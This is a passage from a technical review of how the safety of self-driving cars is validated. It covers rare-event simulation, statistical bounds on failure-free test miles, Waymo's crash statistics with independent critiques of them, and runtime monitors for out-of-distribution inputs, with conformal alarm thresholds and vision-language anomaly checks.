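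In a driving experiment reported in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) modified splitting in two ways. First, they made runs gradually less likely the further they were from failure, rather than discarding every run beyond a fixed level. This let the algorithm follow the direction in which safety decreased fastest. Second, they trained neural networks to reshape the distributions of successive stages so that they overlapped more, which made the ratio between them easier to estimate.

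Two learned drivers in a racing game with randomly generated tracks had nearly the same average score, 903 and 899. A score of 150 or less counted as a failure. Over two million plain simulations, the failure rates were about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the first driver and 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ for the second. Anyone choosing by average score would have picked the driver that failed more than twice as often.

The table shows the relative errors for a limited budget of simulations, calculated from the variances over ten trials.

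| Method | First driver | Second driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain simulation | 104% | 98% |
| Multilevel splitting | 101% | 90% |
| Neural bridge sampling | 48% | 35% |

Neural bridge sampling was clearly better, but an error of 48% is still large, and a single trial could have ranked the drivers wrongly. The reference rates are also uncertain, because two million simulations produce only about 50 and 19 failures at these rates. In another task, with a very irregular failure region, multilevel splitting had a larger error than plain simulation, so an advanced method may not reduce the number of simulations needed.

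### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng, Sun and colleagues applied importance sampling to simulated traffic in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). The vehicles around the car under test normally drove as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, a neural network made one of them attempt a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, with a learned probability. The researchers weighted each crash by the probability of its sequence of events in ordinary traffic divided by the probability of that sequence under the network, so crashes that the network had made more common counted for less.

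Most moments of driving are not dangerous, so a network trained on every moment learns very little. Feng and colleagues removed the safe moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. On a simulated two-lane highway, this removed 99.78% of the steps. They trained the network to reduce the variance of the crash estimate rather than to cause as many crashes as possible.

In an alternative version, the network learned from the traffic it was generating at the time. Crashes became more common during training, but the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low. The final version avoided this error by learning from traffic generated by a fixed policy.

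On the highway, plain simulation needed 1.9 × 10⁸ tests to estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence. The trained environment needed 9.1 × 10⁴ on average, about 2,100 times fewer. Its raw crash rate was 3.2 × 10⁻³ per test, about 20,000 times the natural rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷, but the weighted rate agreed with plain simulation. This agreement is good evidence that the method works, though the comparison has limited precision because the 234 million plain tests contained only about 37 crashes.

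The researchers also drove a real car on two test tracks while it reacted to virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one, and calculated that plain testing would have needed more than 20 million on each. Nobody could run that many tests to check the results, so the small apparent error on the tracks is weaker evidence than the simulated comparison. It would not include the effect of any group of crashes that the virtual traffic never provoked.

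### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Feng and colleagues mainly varied the surrounding vehicles and the shape of the road. They left out factors such as weather, which they suggested adding with more data. *TeraSim* (2025) builds a traffic simulator around a related technique that the same research group published in 2021. The simulator can produce several unlikely events in succession during continuous driving. This is closer to real traffic than a short, prepared scenario, because one driver's mistake can lead to another's. The failures the simulator finds depend on the car under test.

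*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) tries to make the dangerous behaviour itself more realistic. Its simulator retrieves records of real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users. These records contain behaviour that ordinary driving data largely lacks. But they mostly show how human drivers crash, an objection Arief and co-workers had already raised to test catalogues compiled from crash databases. To estimate a failure rate from such scenes, engineers also have to know how much more often the scenes occur in the simulator than on real streets.

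In *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, Helal and Elvira (2026) try to avoid missing groups of failures by training several samplers together and penalising them for overlapping, which pushes them towards different failures. They also draw some samples from a broad exploratory distribution. The method does not need known failures to start from or information about how many groups exist. It is a considerable advance on choosing two bell curves by hand, but the samplers can still miss a small, isolated group.

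### One estimate for each model of the street

All these estimates hold only for the environment model *p*(*x*) that the engineers chose. Sinha and colleagues assume that this model is known and warn that a gap between it and reality could lead to overconfidence. One of their experiments shows that even a small gap can matter. Other researchers had formally proved that a controller would drive a simulated car up a hill from any starting position within a certain range, as long as the car started at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting speed, which the proof did not cover, the controller failed about 16 times in a million.

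The one-dimensional example is just as sensitive to errors in the environment model. If the standard deviation of the disturbance is 1.1 instead of 1, the probability of exceeding 5 rises from 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.74 × 10⁻⁶. A 10% error in the standard deviation makes the estimate wrong by a factor of nearly ten, while the sampling error is only 10%. If the standard deviation stays at 1 but the distribution has heavier tails (a rescaled Student's *t* distribution with ten degrees of freedom), the probability is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, or about 400 times the original value.

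Engineers should therefore repeat the estimate for several plausible models. Importance sampling can let them reuse the same simulations and recompute only the weights. In the example, the same 570 samples give the probability for a standard deviation of 1.1 with an error of about 9%. For the heavy-tailed model, however, the weights have infinite variance, so the engineers need new samples from a wider distribution.

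A report for the parked row could look like this, with invented figures for a car that passes at 17 mph.

| Model of the street | Collisions per million passes | 95% sampling interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrians move like recorded adults | 0.8 | 0.6–1.0 |
| Some pedestrians are running children | 2.1 | 1.7–2.5 |
| People also get out of vehicles in the row | 6.5 | 5.2–7.8 |
| Missed detections last for a full second | 14 | 11–17 |

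Each of the last three rows changes one feature of the first, so the team should add a row that combines all three changes. It should not report only the average of the four rates, which is 5.9, unless it has evidence for giving the models equal weight. It should also keep the intervals separate, because they cover only sampling error, not uncertainty about the model. Sinha and colleagues mention a more systematic approach, which calculates the highest failure probability over a set of models near the original one, though someone still has to decide how large that set should be.

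If the company has set a limit of five collisions per million passes (also invented), the car meets it under the first two models and exceeds it under the others. To decide, the team needs recordings of how often people climb out of parked vehicles and measurements of how long missed detections last, rather than more simulations with the first model. Alternatively, it can repeat the estimates for a car that passes the gaps at 10 mph. If the rates are then below five per million under every model, including the combined one, the decision no longer depends on which of these models is right.

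## Estimating how much danger testing has not revealed

The collision rates estimated for the parked row cover only what engineers put into the simulator. Real streets also contain hazards they left out, so a fleet that drives there for a million miles without a collision provides some evidence about those hazards, though the evidence is weaker than a million miles makes it sound.

### The value of miles without a failure

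Suppose that failures occur independently, at a constant average rate of *r* per mile. The number of failures in *n* miles then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of none is e^(−*rn*). To find an upper limit for *r*, engineers look for the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* = −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After a car drives a million miles without a failure, its testers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most three per million miles. This means that a car with a higher rate would pass such a test less than one time in 20, not that this car has a 95% probability of being that safe. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) warns against confusing the two.

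Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, applied the formula to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

If one person dies during the test, the same confidence requires 435 million miles. The engineers have to choose between the two tests before they start. If they plan for 275 million miles, record a death and then carry on to 435 million, a car with exactly the average US fatality rate will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

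### The limits of testing

Aviation engineers often want software whose failure could bring down an airliner to fail less than once in 10⁹ hours. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years for 1,000 copies running continuously. Butler and Finelli concluded in the early 1990s that testing cannot establish failure rates below about 10⁻⁷ per hour. Removing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help enough, because each remaining bug takes longer to cause a failure.

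Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics to reach a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes what somebody believes before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats all failure rates as equally plausible, the probability of driving another *m* miles without a failure after *n* failure-free miles is *n*/(*n* + *m*). A fleet with a million failure-free miles has only an even chance of completing a second million without a failure, and about a 9% chance of completing another ten million. Anyone who wants much better odds needs reasons from outside the test to trust the system.

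The number of test miles required depends on the choice of prior. A prior that treats all rates equally gives the same limit as before, 3/*n*. The Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative, puts more weight on rates near zero and gives 1.9/*n*, which would reduce Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to 176 million. The change in starting belief alone removes those 99 million miles, without any new evidence about the car. Betschinske and colleagues recommend treating all rates equally until the field agrees on a method for using other knowledge.

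### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a car before they test it, but they can rarely justify a full prior distribution. Littlewood, Strigini and others later developed *conservative Bayesian inference* for this situation. The engineers state a partial belief, and the method uses the least favourable prior compatible with it.

Suppose the engineers believe with probability *θ* that the car's rate of fatal failures is at most a tenth of the human rate *h*. The least favourable prior puts all of *θ* at exactly *h*/10, because a clean record is less likely there than at any lower rate. It puts the rest just above *h*, where a car that is too dangerous has the best chance of passing. After *n* miles without a death, the odds that the car is no worse than the human average are at least

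*θ*/(1 − *θ*) × e^(0.9*hn*).

A probability of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. With *h* at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, engineers who start out 90% sure that the car is safe need 76 million miles to become 95% sure. They need 159 million if they start at 80%, and 300 million if they start at 50%. The last figure is more than the simple bound requires, though the comparison is rough because the simple bound isn't a probability that the car is safe.

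So the method reduces the test miles needed only for people who already have a strong and specific prior belief, and the safety argument then relies on the evidence for that belief. Hazard analyses and simulated failure rates could support it, but the record of earlier predictions would be better evidence. A team that was 90% sure about each of 20 previous designs should have been right about roughly 18 of them. The test miles can't support the prior belief, because the engineers would then count them twice.

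A single death also removes all confidence, because the least favourable prior can put *θ* at a rate of exactly zero, which the death rules out. To continue, the engineers must add a second belief about the lowest rate that any such car could achieve.

### Two worlds with the same failure rate

These bounds apply to a car that does not change. Developers hope to do better by fixing every failure they find, and whether that works depends on how many kinds of failure there are. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two imaginary worlds where a car meets an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles. One has 100 kinds of surprise and the other has 100,000, all equally common. The table follows his example through a billion miles of testing, assuming the developers then fix every kind they have seen and break nothing else.

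| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surprises during the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average occurrences of each kind | 10 | 0.01 |
| Share of kinds seen | Over 99.99% | 1.0% |
| Average miles per surprise after the fixes | 22 billion | 1.01 million |

If there are 100 kinds of surprise, the developers have probably seen them all, but if there are 100,000, they have fixed nearly a thousand problems and made the car about 1% better. The number of surprises was the same in both cases, so a company that tracked only its failure rate could not tell which case it was in.

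In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman tentatively claims that the real world has a heavy tail. If it does, he argues, repeatedly driving the car and fixing its failures may never make it acceptably safe, and the car will also need to recognise when it is facing something new.

Even the kinds that testers have seen may be hard to fix by retraining. In the world with 100,000 kinds, nearly all the kinds seen have occurred only once. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, analyse a network that learns from ordinary driving in which only one case in a million carries useful information. Under a simplifying assumption, the variance of each learning step is at least a million times higher than if the network could learn from the informative cases alone. The informative cases are difficult to pick out because they include near misses as well as crashes.

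The 1% improvement assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise, but some fixes remove many. Slowing down at gaps, for example, would protect many children who never appeared in a test. Developers who look for such fixes may achieve more than a 1% improvement.

### Counting the surprises seen once

A test log does contain a clue about which world the car is in. If most surprises are repeats, few kinds probably remain, whereas a log full of one-off events suggests many more. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which comes from the work of I. J. Good and Alan Turing, turns this into a number:

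*P*(next surprise is of a new kind) ≈ *N*₁/*N*,

where *N*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and *N* the number of all surprises.

A kind of surprise expected to occur *λ* times during the test makes up a share *λ*/*N* of all surprises and goes unseen with probability e^(−*λ*), so it contributes (*λ*/*N*)e^(−*λ*) to the share still hidden. The probability of seeing it exactly once is *λ*e^(−*λ*), which is *N* times as large. Summing these contributions over all kinds gives the formula.

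In the world with 100 kinds, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once is 0.045, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of about 0.00005. In the world with 100,000 kinds, about 990 occur exactly once, so the estimate is 0.99. A log from the smaller world would usually contain no one-off events and give an estimate of zero, which shouldn't be taken literally, especially if the log is short.

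Dividing *N*₁ by the miles driven gives the rate at which new kinds of surprise appear. Suppose a fleet has logged 40 surprises in 20 million miles, and 25 of them were of kinds seen only once. The next surprise then has a 62.5% chance of being a new kind, and new kinds appear about 1.25 times per million miles. The estimate covers frequency but not severity, so a new kind could be anything from a harmless stop to a child trapped under the car.

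### Categories, independence and change

To use the formula, people must agree on what counts as a kind of event. An analyst who logs every child between parked vehicles under one heading will have fewer one-off events than one who separates dark coats from light ones and vans from SUVs. With fine enough categories, every event is unique and the estimate is 1. A sensible rule is to treat two surprises as the same kind if one fix would prevent both. The team should settle the categories before it looks at the counts.

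The surprises also have to be independent. The 63 stoppages reported in the San Francisco power cut, for example, should count as one event. Logging them as separate surprises of the same kind would increase *N* without changing *N*₁, making it seem that little remained to be discovered.

Finally, the environment and the car have to stay the same, but software updates keep changing the car. Waymo (2026) reports driving more than four million miles a week. If a release stayed on the road for a hypothetical six weeks, it would cover about 24 million miles, and driving them without a failure would put the upper limit on its failure rate at one per eight million miles. Adding 200 million failure-free miles from earlier releases would appear to lower that limit to one per 75 million. But the miles can be combined only if the updates changed nothing relevant to the failure, and developers issue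 updates to change how the car behaves.

New cities cause the same problem. Waymo notes that the cities in its comparison have no appreciable snowfall, so even a billion more miles there would provide no evidence about children crossing between snowbanks. Keeping separate logs for each release and city partly solves this. If the share of one-off events jumps after an update or a move to a new city, the old log no longer reliably predicts what the system will encounter.

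### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo has by far the largest public record of driverless miles. Its safety data page covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The counts below are calculated from the published figures. The intervals use the exact Poisson method that Waymo applies to its crash rates, and they do not include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

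| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, regardless of fault. The human benchmark comes from police reports and traffic volumes in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights this benchmark towards the areas where its cars drive most, since crash rates differ between parts of a city. Both rates count crashed vehicles per mile, because a police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, and comparing Waymo's vehicles with human crashes would nearly double Waymo's apparent crash rate relative to human drivers.

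Many minor injuries never get reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the correction. The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, and it can't include the harm done when a stopped Waymo car delays a fire engine.

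An earlier Waymo analysis of 56.7 million miles found a 92% reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians, almost the same as today's figure. This is mild evidence that pooling many software releases has not hidden a large change, though the newer total includes the older miles.

### Independent checks

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. Researchers there counted 64 crashes serious enough for a police report, including those that only damaged property, in about 50 million driverless miles. That rate was 68% below that of human drivers. With so few crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction, calculated as above, runs from about 60% to 76%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher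 than that of human drivers, on a small sample.

The study supports Waymo's basic claim but finds a smaller reduction, which shows how much the size of the advantage depends on the crashes, years and places compared. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on automated vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The researchers could not calculate a rate for any of Waymo's competitors because only Waymo's mileage was available.

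Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, lists further limits. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slower crashes injure fewer people. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the study doesn't show that Waymo is safer than an attentive driver. Waymo also had a larger share of its crashes in the dark than human drivers did, possibly because the cars see worse at night or because robotaxis do more of their driving then. Analysts also caution, according to Quartz (2026), that the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads.

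The counts of crashes with reported injuries or airbag deployments are large enough to show that Waymo's cars have such crashes less often than the average driver on these streets. Waymo's cars have had three serious-injury crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. This is enough to show that their rate is lower, but the true rate is still uncertain by a factor of about 14. In a single city, it can be unclear whether the rate is lower at all. By March 2026, Waymo had had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where 1.2 would have been expected at the human rate, but a fleet of average human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time.

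Waymo writes that it hasn't driven enough to detect a difference in fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately. Its 271.3 million miles are just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that bound applies only if there were no deaths and the software stayed the same throughout.

The averages are even less informative about a rare event that harms many people. Suppose a hypothetical fault in a map update caused an accident that killed ten people once every 300 million miles on average. A fleet would have a 40% chance of driving 271 million miles without such an accident. Yet the fault alone would cause about 3.3 deaths per 100 million miles, three times the US rate of road deaths from all causes. The empty car that drove into floodwater in San Antonio is a milder, real case. The incident added no injuries to the statistics, but it exposed a fault that led to a recall.

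### Proposals to drive fewer miles

Since few companies can drive hundreds of millions of miles before a launch, researchers have looked for ways to validate the residual risk with less driving. Betschinske and colleagues review these proposals, starting from an example in ISO 21448 for automatic emergency braking. The hazard is braking for no reason, which could cause a rear-end collision. The developers find the rate *A* at which human drivers have such collisions and use it as the upper limit for false braking. To show with confidence 1 − *α* that the system meets this limit, they must drive −ln(*α*)/*A* miles without false braking. If humans had one rear-end collision every two million miles (an invented figure), 95% confidence would take six million miles. ISO's example uses only 67%, which would take 2.2 million. Lowering the confidence is the easiest way to reduce the mileage, but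 Betschinske and colleagues warn that doing so without good reasons could look like negligence.

A more promising idea is that hazardous behaviour rarely ends in harm. Suppose society accepts one serious injury per 100 million miles at parked rows, and a car sometimes passes a gap too fast. If somebody steps out in one such pass in 10,000, the car hits that person half the time, and one impact in ten causes a serious injury, then only one fast pass in 200,000 does serious harm. The car may then pass a gap too fast once every 500 miles, and 1,500 miles without a fast pass would be enough instead of 300 million. (All these figures are invented.)

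The saving depends entirely on the three probabilities. If children step out ten times as often near schools, the test there has to be ten times as long. The developers can't simply use the values from human driving, because an automated car's behavior partly determines which situations it gets into.

A related proposal splits the hazardous behaviour into a frequent trigger and a rarer response. For instance, an emergency braking system brakes needlessly when it wrongly predicts a collision and then acts on the prediction. Developers can count the wrong predictions on the road and use old recordings to estimate how often a wrong prediction leads to braking. If each estimate has 97.5% confidence, the two together have at least 95%, because their chances of error add up to at most 5%. The method assumes that the old recordings produce the same mix of wrong predictions as the new car would.

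In *sequential testing*, developers check the evidence after every failure and either stop or continue, using rules that account for the repeated checks. The main benefit is that they don't have to start again after one failure. Sequential testing can also shorten the minimum distance, but at 99% confidence, a test that does so will fail more than 92% of cars that are as good as the developers hope theirs is.

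Betschinske and colleagues assess five other approaches, each of which replaces road miles with an assumption.

| Approach | How it saves miles | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redundant channels | Each channel gets an easier target | The channels fail independently, or a model captures how their failures are linked |
| High-yield routes | Cars drive where trouble is more likely, and engineers reweight the results | Engineers know how common those conditions are, and the conditions really cause the failures |
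| Extreme value analysis | Engineers extrapolate from near misses | The chosen measure of closeness leads smoothly from near misses to failures |
| Replayed recordings | New software runs on old sensor data | New sensors would have recorded the same things, and traffic has not changed |
| Scenario tests | Engineers weight each test by how often its scenario occurs | The catalogue is complete, and nothing unexpected happens between the tested values |

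Some of these assumptions are already in doubt. Other researchers have shown that a system's behaviour does not always change smoothly between tested values. The reviewers found no published method for calculating how many miles high-yield routes save. Their only source on adapting old recordings to new sensors was a 2021 company press release.

The reviewers conclude that none of the approaches can fully replace driving on real roads. Continental, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, funded the work, and the reviewers call their ratings subjective. Their conclusion still fits the mathematics, because each approach either needs road data to estimate its probabilities or relies on a list of scenarios that only more driving can check.

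The draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, is less strict. It suggests that cars that drive themselves with a person ready to take over need about as much road testing as today's assistance systems, which the driver supervises constantly. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the usual formula would require a distance too long to drive. The draft's figure is therefore a judgement about what is practical, and other evidence has to make up for the missing distance.

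## Detecting broken assumptions in operation and responding safely

Some dangers that testing misses will first appear on the road, where a car may still be able to react before anyone gets hurt. To do so, it needs a *monitor*, software that runs alongside the driving system and raises an alarm when a condition for safe operation seems to have failed. It also needs a way to respond that doesn't create a new danger.

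### Four kinds of monitor

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by whether they check the operating conditions, the input or the model's own behaviour. This section adds a fourth kind, which checks the assumptions in the register, and applies all four to the parked row.

| Monitor | What it compares | What it can detect | What it misses |
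| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ODD limits | Measured conditions with permitted ranges | Heavier rain than the design allows | A child stepping out on a clear morning |
| Named assumption | An observable sign with an entry in the register | People who first appear in the road | An assumption that nobody wrote down |
| Out-of-distribution input | The new input with the training data | An image full of glare | An ordinary image that the detector gets wrong |
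| Inconsistency | Two components, or one component over time | A lidar detection without a camera detection | A child whom every sensor misses |

An ODD monitor checks each measured value against its range. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) defines such ranges for a self-parking car, with rain in centimetres per hour, fog as visibility in metres and light in lux. It then refines the limits by fitting a decision tree to simulated drives. One pair of the resulting rules, for driving in heavy rain at more than 57 km/h, accepts fog values up to about 2,615 and rejects higher ones. If these values are visibilities, as in the paper's table of ranges, the monitor would accept thick fog and reject thinner fog. This may be an accident of the simulated data, and an engineer would have to read the rules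 to catch it.

The software can monitor the assumption that people about to cross are first visible on the pavement by recording where the sensors first detect each pedestrian. It might raise an alarm if more than three of the last 50 people on a street first appeared in the road (an invented threshold). A fleet can pool these counts, so the alarm may come before any single car has met many such people.

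Sometimes engineers know the requirement but not which conditions could make the system violate it. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, describe how to learn a monitor from simulation. Their example is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that uses camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway's centreline. The aircraft must not be more than 2.5 metres from the centreline for more than ten time steps. The engineers simulate many combinations of weather, time of day and skid marks, and cut each run into short windows. They label each window by whether a violation follows within a set number of steps, and train the monitor to predict the label from conditions that the aircraft can measure. The monitor must predict far enough ahead for the fallback to work. Torfah and colleagues suggest leaving the camera images out of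 the monitor's input, since a monitor should use more reliable data than the component it checks.

A simple consistency monitor could raise an alarm when a tracked object changes class twice within two seconds. In Tempe, this rule would have fired 4.2 seconds before impact, when the system had changed the woman's classification from vehicle to other and back. But the rule was designed with hindsight, and nobody knows how often it would have fired for harmless objects on the same road.

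### Scoring how unusual an input is

To detect out-of-distribution inputs, Dario and colleagues use a simple density-based method on images of runways. They calculate four properties of every training image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges. They fit a distribution to each property and mark the most extreme values, for example the outermost 1%, as unfamiliar. During operation, the monitor rejects an image if any of its four values is unfamiliar.

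This method can't detect an input that lies in a gap within the training data. Koopman gives the example of a car trained on dry and wet roads that then meets a damp one. Suppose wetness runs from 0 to 1, with dry roads in the data below 0.1 and wet ones above 0.8. A damp road at 0.45 is far from both extremes, so the monitor accepts it. A distance-based score would measure how far the input is from its nearest neighbours in the training data. Here that distance is at least 0.35, far more than for a typical dry or wet road. Real detectors usually apply the same idea to the hundreds of numbers a network computes internally for each image.

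### A conformal threshold

Whichever score the engineers choose, they have to decide how high it must be to raise an alarm. *Conformal* methods set this threshold with a guarantee about false alarms:

1. Set aside *n* ordinary images that played no part in training, and calculate their scores.
2. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate *α*.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, as the threshold.
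4. Raise an alarm if a new image scores higher.

With 999 images and an *α* of 1%, the threshold is the 990th-lowest score. The guarantee requires the new image and the 999 old ones to be *exchangeable*, which means that every order of the 1,000 is equally likely. The new score then has the same chance of taking any rank from 1 to 1,000. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, which happens at most 1% of the time. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution.

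Exchangeability is still a strong assumption. It fails if engineers collect the images in summer and the car drives in winter, or if all 999 images are successive frames from one drive, which resemble each other far more than they resemble next week's frames. The 1% is also an average. If a tenth of the driving happens at night, false-alarm rates of 0.1% by day and 9.1% at night would meet the guarantee. The guarantee covers only ordinary inputs, so it doesn't limit how many novel inputs the monitor misses.

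### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that one scene in 10,000 is novel, and that a monitor detects 95% of novel scenes and raises false alarms on 1% of ordinary ones. A million scenes then include 100 novel ones, of which it detects 95. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are right, or about 0.9%. If a scene lasts ten seconds, the car gets an alarm about every 17 minutes, nearly always for nothing. (All these figures are invented.)

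Requiring the alarm to persist helps if false alarms are brief. Suppose the car reacts only after three alarms in a row. If errors were independent from one check to the next, the monitor would still detect 86% of novel scenes and raise about one false alarm per million scenes, so about 99% of its alarms would be correct. But a smeared lens can cause a false alarm on every check. If one false alarm in ten has a lasting cause like this, about 1,000 false alarms per million scenes remain, and only 8% of alarms are correct.

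Waiting also leaves less distance in which to stop. At ten checks a second, the second and third checks take another 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 17 mph covers 1.5 metres. In the earlier test, the dummy came into view at 8 metres and the car needed 6.4 metres to stop, so the wait would use up nearly all of the remaining 1.6 metres. Waiting makes more sense for conditions that do harm only when they last. Torfah and colleagues point out that the aircraft can recover from a small patch of skid marks but may leave the runway on a long one.

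A graded response avoids some of this conflict. The car can slow down on the first alarm, which does little harm if the alarm is false, and take a more drastic step only if the alarm persists. Slowing down unnecessarily every 17 minutes is annoying, but stopping that often would make the service unusable and eventually cause a rear-end collision.

### Novelty and danger

Dario and colleagues tested a runway detector on 2,212 synthetic images. It failed their strict standard for locating the runway on 20.2% of them. They then added three monitors. One checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the ODD, and another used the four image properties. The third clustered the internal values the network had produced for correct detections, drew boxes around the clusters, and rejected any detection whose values fell outside every box. The last column below is calculated from their results.

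| Monitor | Images with errors let through | Good images rejected | Share of rejected images that had errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20.2% | 0 | – |
| ODD limits | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image properties | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal values | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the three monitors halved the errors let through, but they rejected 40.8% of all images. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have reduced the errors let through to 12.0%. The detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that all three monitors accepted. Dario and colleagues take the nearly additive gains as evidence that the monitors complement each other, though they concede that the system is still available too rarely for safety-critical use. On these images, only the monitor of internal values did much better than chance.

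The reason is that an input's novelty depends on the training data, while its danger depends on what the model does with it and what the vehicle does next. When the researchers added dense artificial fog, the image monitor rejected 94.7% of the images, although the detector was right on 70.7% of them. Under moderate frosted-glass blur, the detector was wrong on 38.6% of the images, and the same monitor missed about 85% of those errors. The monitor of internal values was also weak on corrupted images. Under the strongest noise, the detector failed on 81.6% of the images, and this monitor rejected fewer than 6% of those failures.

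How unfamiliar something looks does not determine how dangerous the situation is. A carnival float may look like nothing in the training data, yet the car only has to stay behind it, while a child between parked cars can be in danger even if the child looks entirely familiar.

### Familiar objects in an unfamiliar scene

A monitor that compares objects or pixels with the training data is unlikely to detect a scene in which only the arrangement is new. Koopman asks how a car would respond to a student at a street corner wearing a T-shirt printed with a large stop sign. Language models and *vision-language models*, which take in images as well as text, might help because they have learned how such things are normally arranged.

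*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope et al., 2026) describes a monitor that judges the car's response rather than how strange the scene is. The model is given a video clip that ends 2.5 seconds early to hide the outcome. It chooses whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait, and compares that choice with how the car actually moved. In one clip, a car on a highway stops for a stop sign painted on a billboard. The model chose "continue" and correctly reported an anomaly.

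On 235 clips, the monitor caught 77.3% of the inappropriate responses and accepted 88.0% of the appropriate ones. A model that judged each complete video in one step caught 53.6% and accepted 92.8%. The clips came from a video generator and covered only 15 kinds of scene, so results on real streets could be quite different.

The monitor also does worse on the more dangerous errors than the average suggests. In a variant of the test where people had marked the decisive moment in each clip, it caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 missed hazards, such as driving over a fire hose at an active fire. The comparison rule also treats "continue" and "slow" as compatible, so the monitor would not flag a car that kept its speed past a row of parked vehicles when it should have slowed down.

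The model took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor, which is fast enough to sort recordings or advise a car that has already stopped, but too slow to trigger braking. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) aims for lower latency with a model that checks each scene against expectations such as "no unexpected objects in drivable regions". *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives a language model a written description of the scene and asks for a label and a confidence score, so the model can't detect anything the description leaves out.

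*Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) warns that prompting alone is unreliable, and trains a small model on labels that people have checked. In *CAVE* (2025), a test on everyday photographs, the best model was GPT-4o, which is now old. Its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 57%. The models had particular trouble with spatial reasoning, which matters for driving because what an object means on a road often depends on its position.

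### Slowing down, switching and stopping

Once an alarm seems credible, the system can hand control to a simpler controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends the *Simplex architecture*, in which a learned controller drives unless a monitor detects trouble, and then a verified controller takes over. The verified controller may do no more than keep the vehicle in its lane and brake, which makes it simple enough for engineers to prove properties of its behavior.

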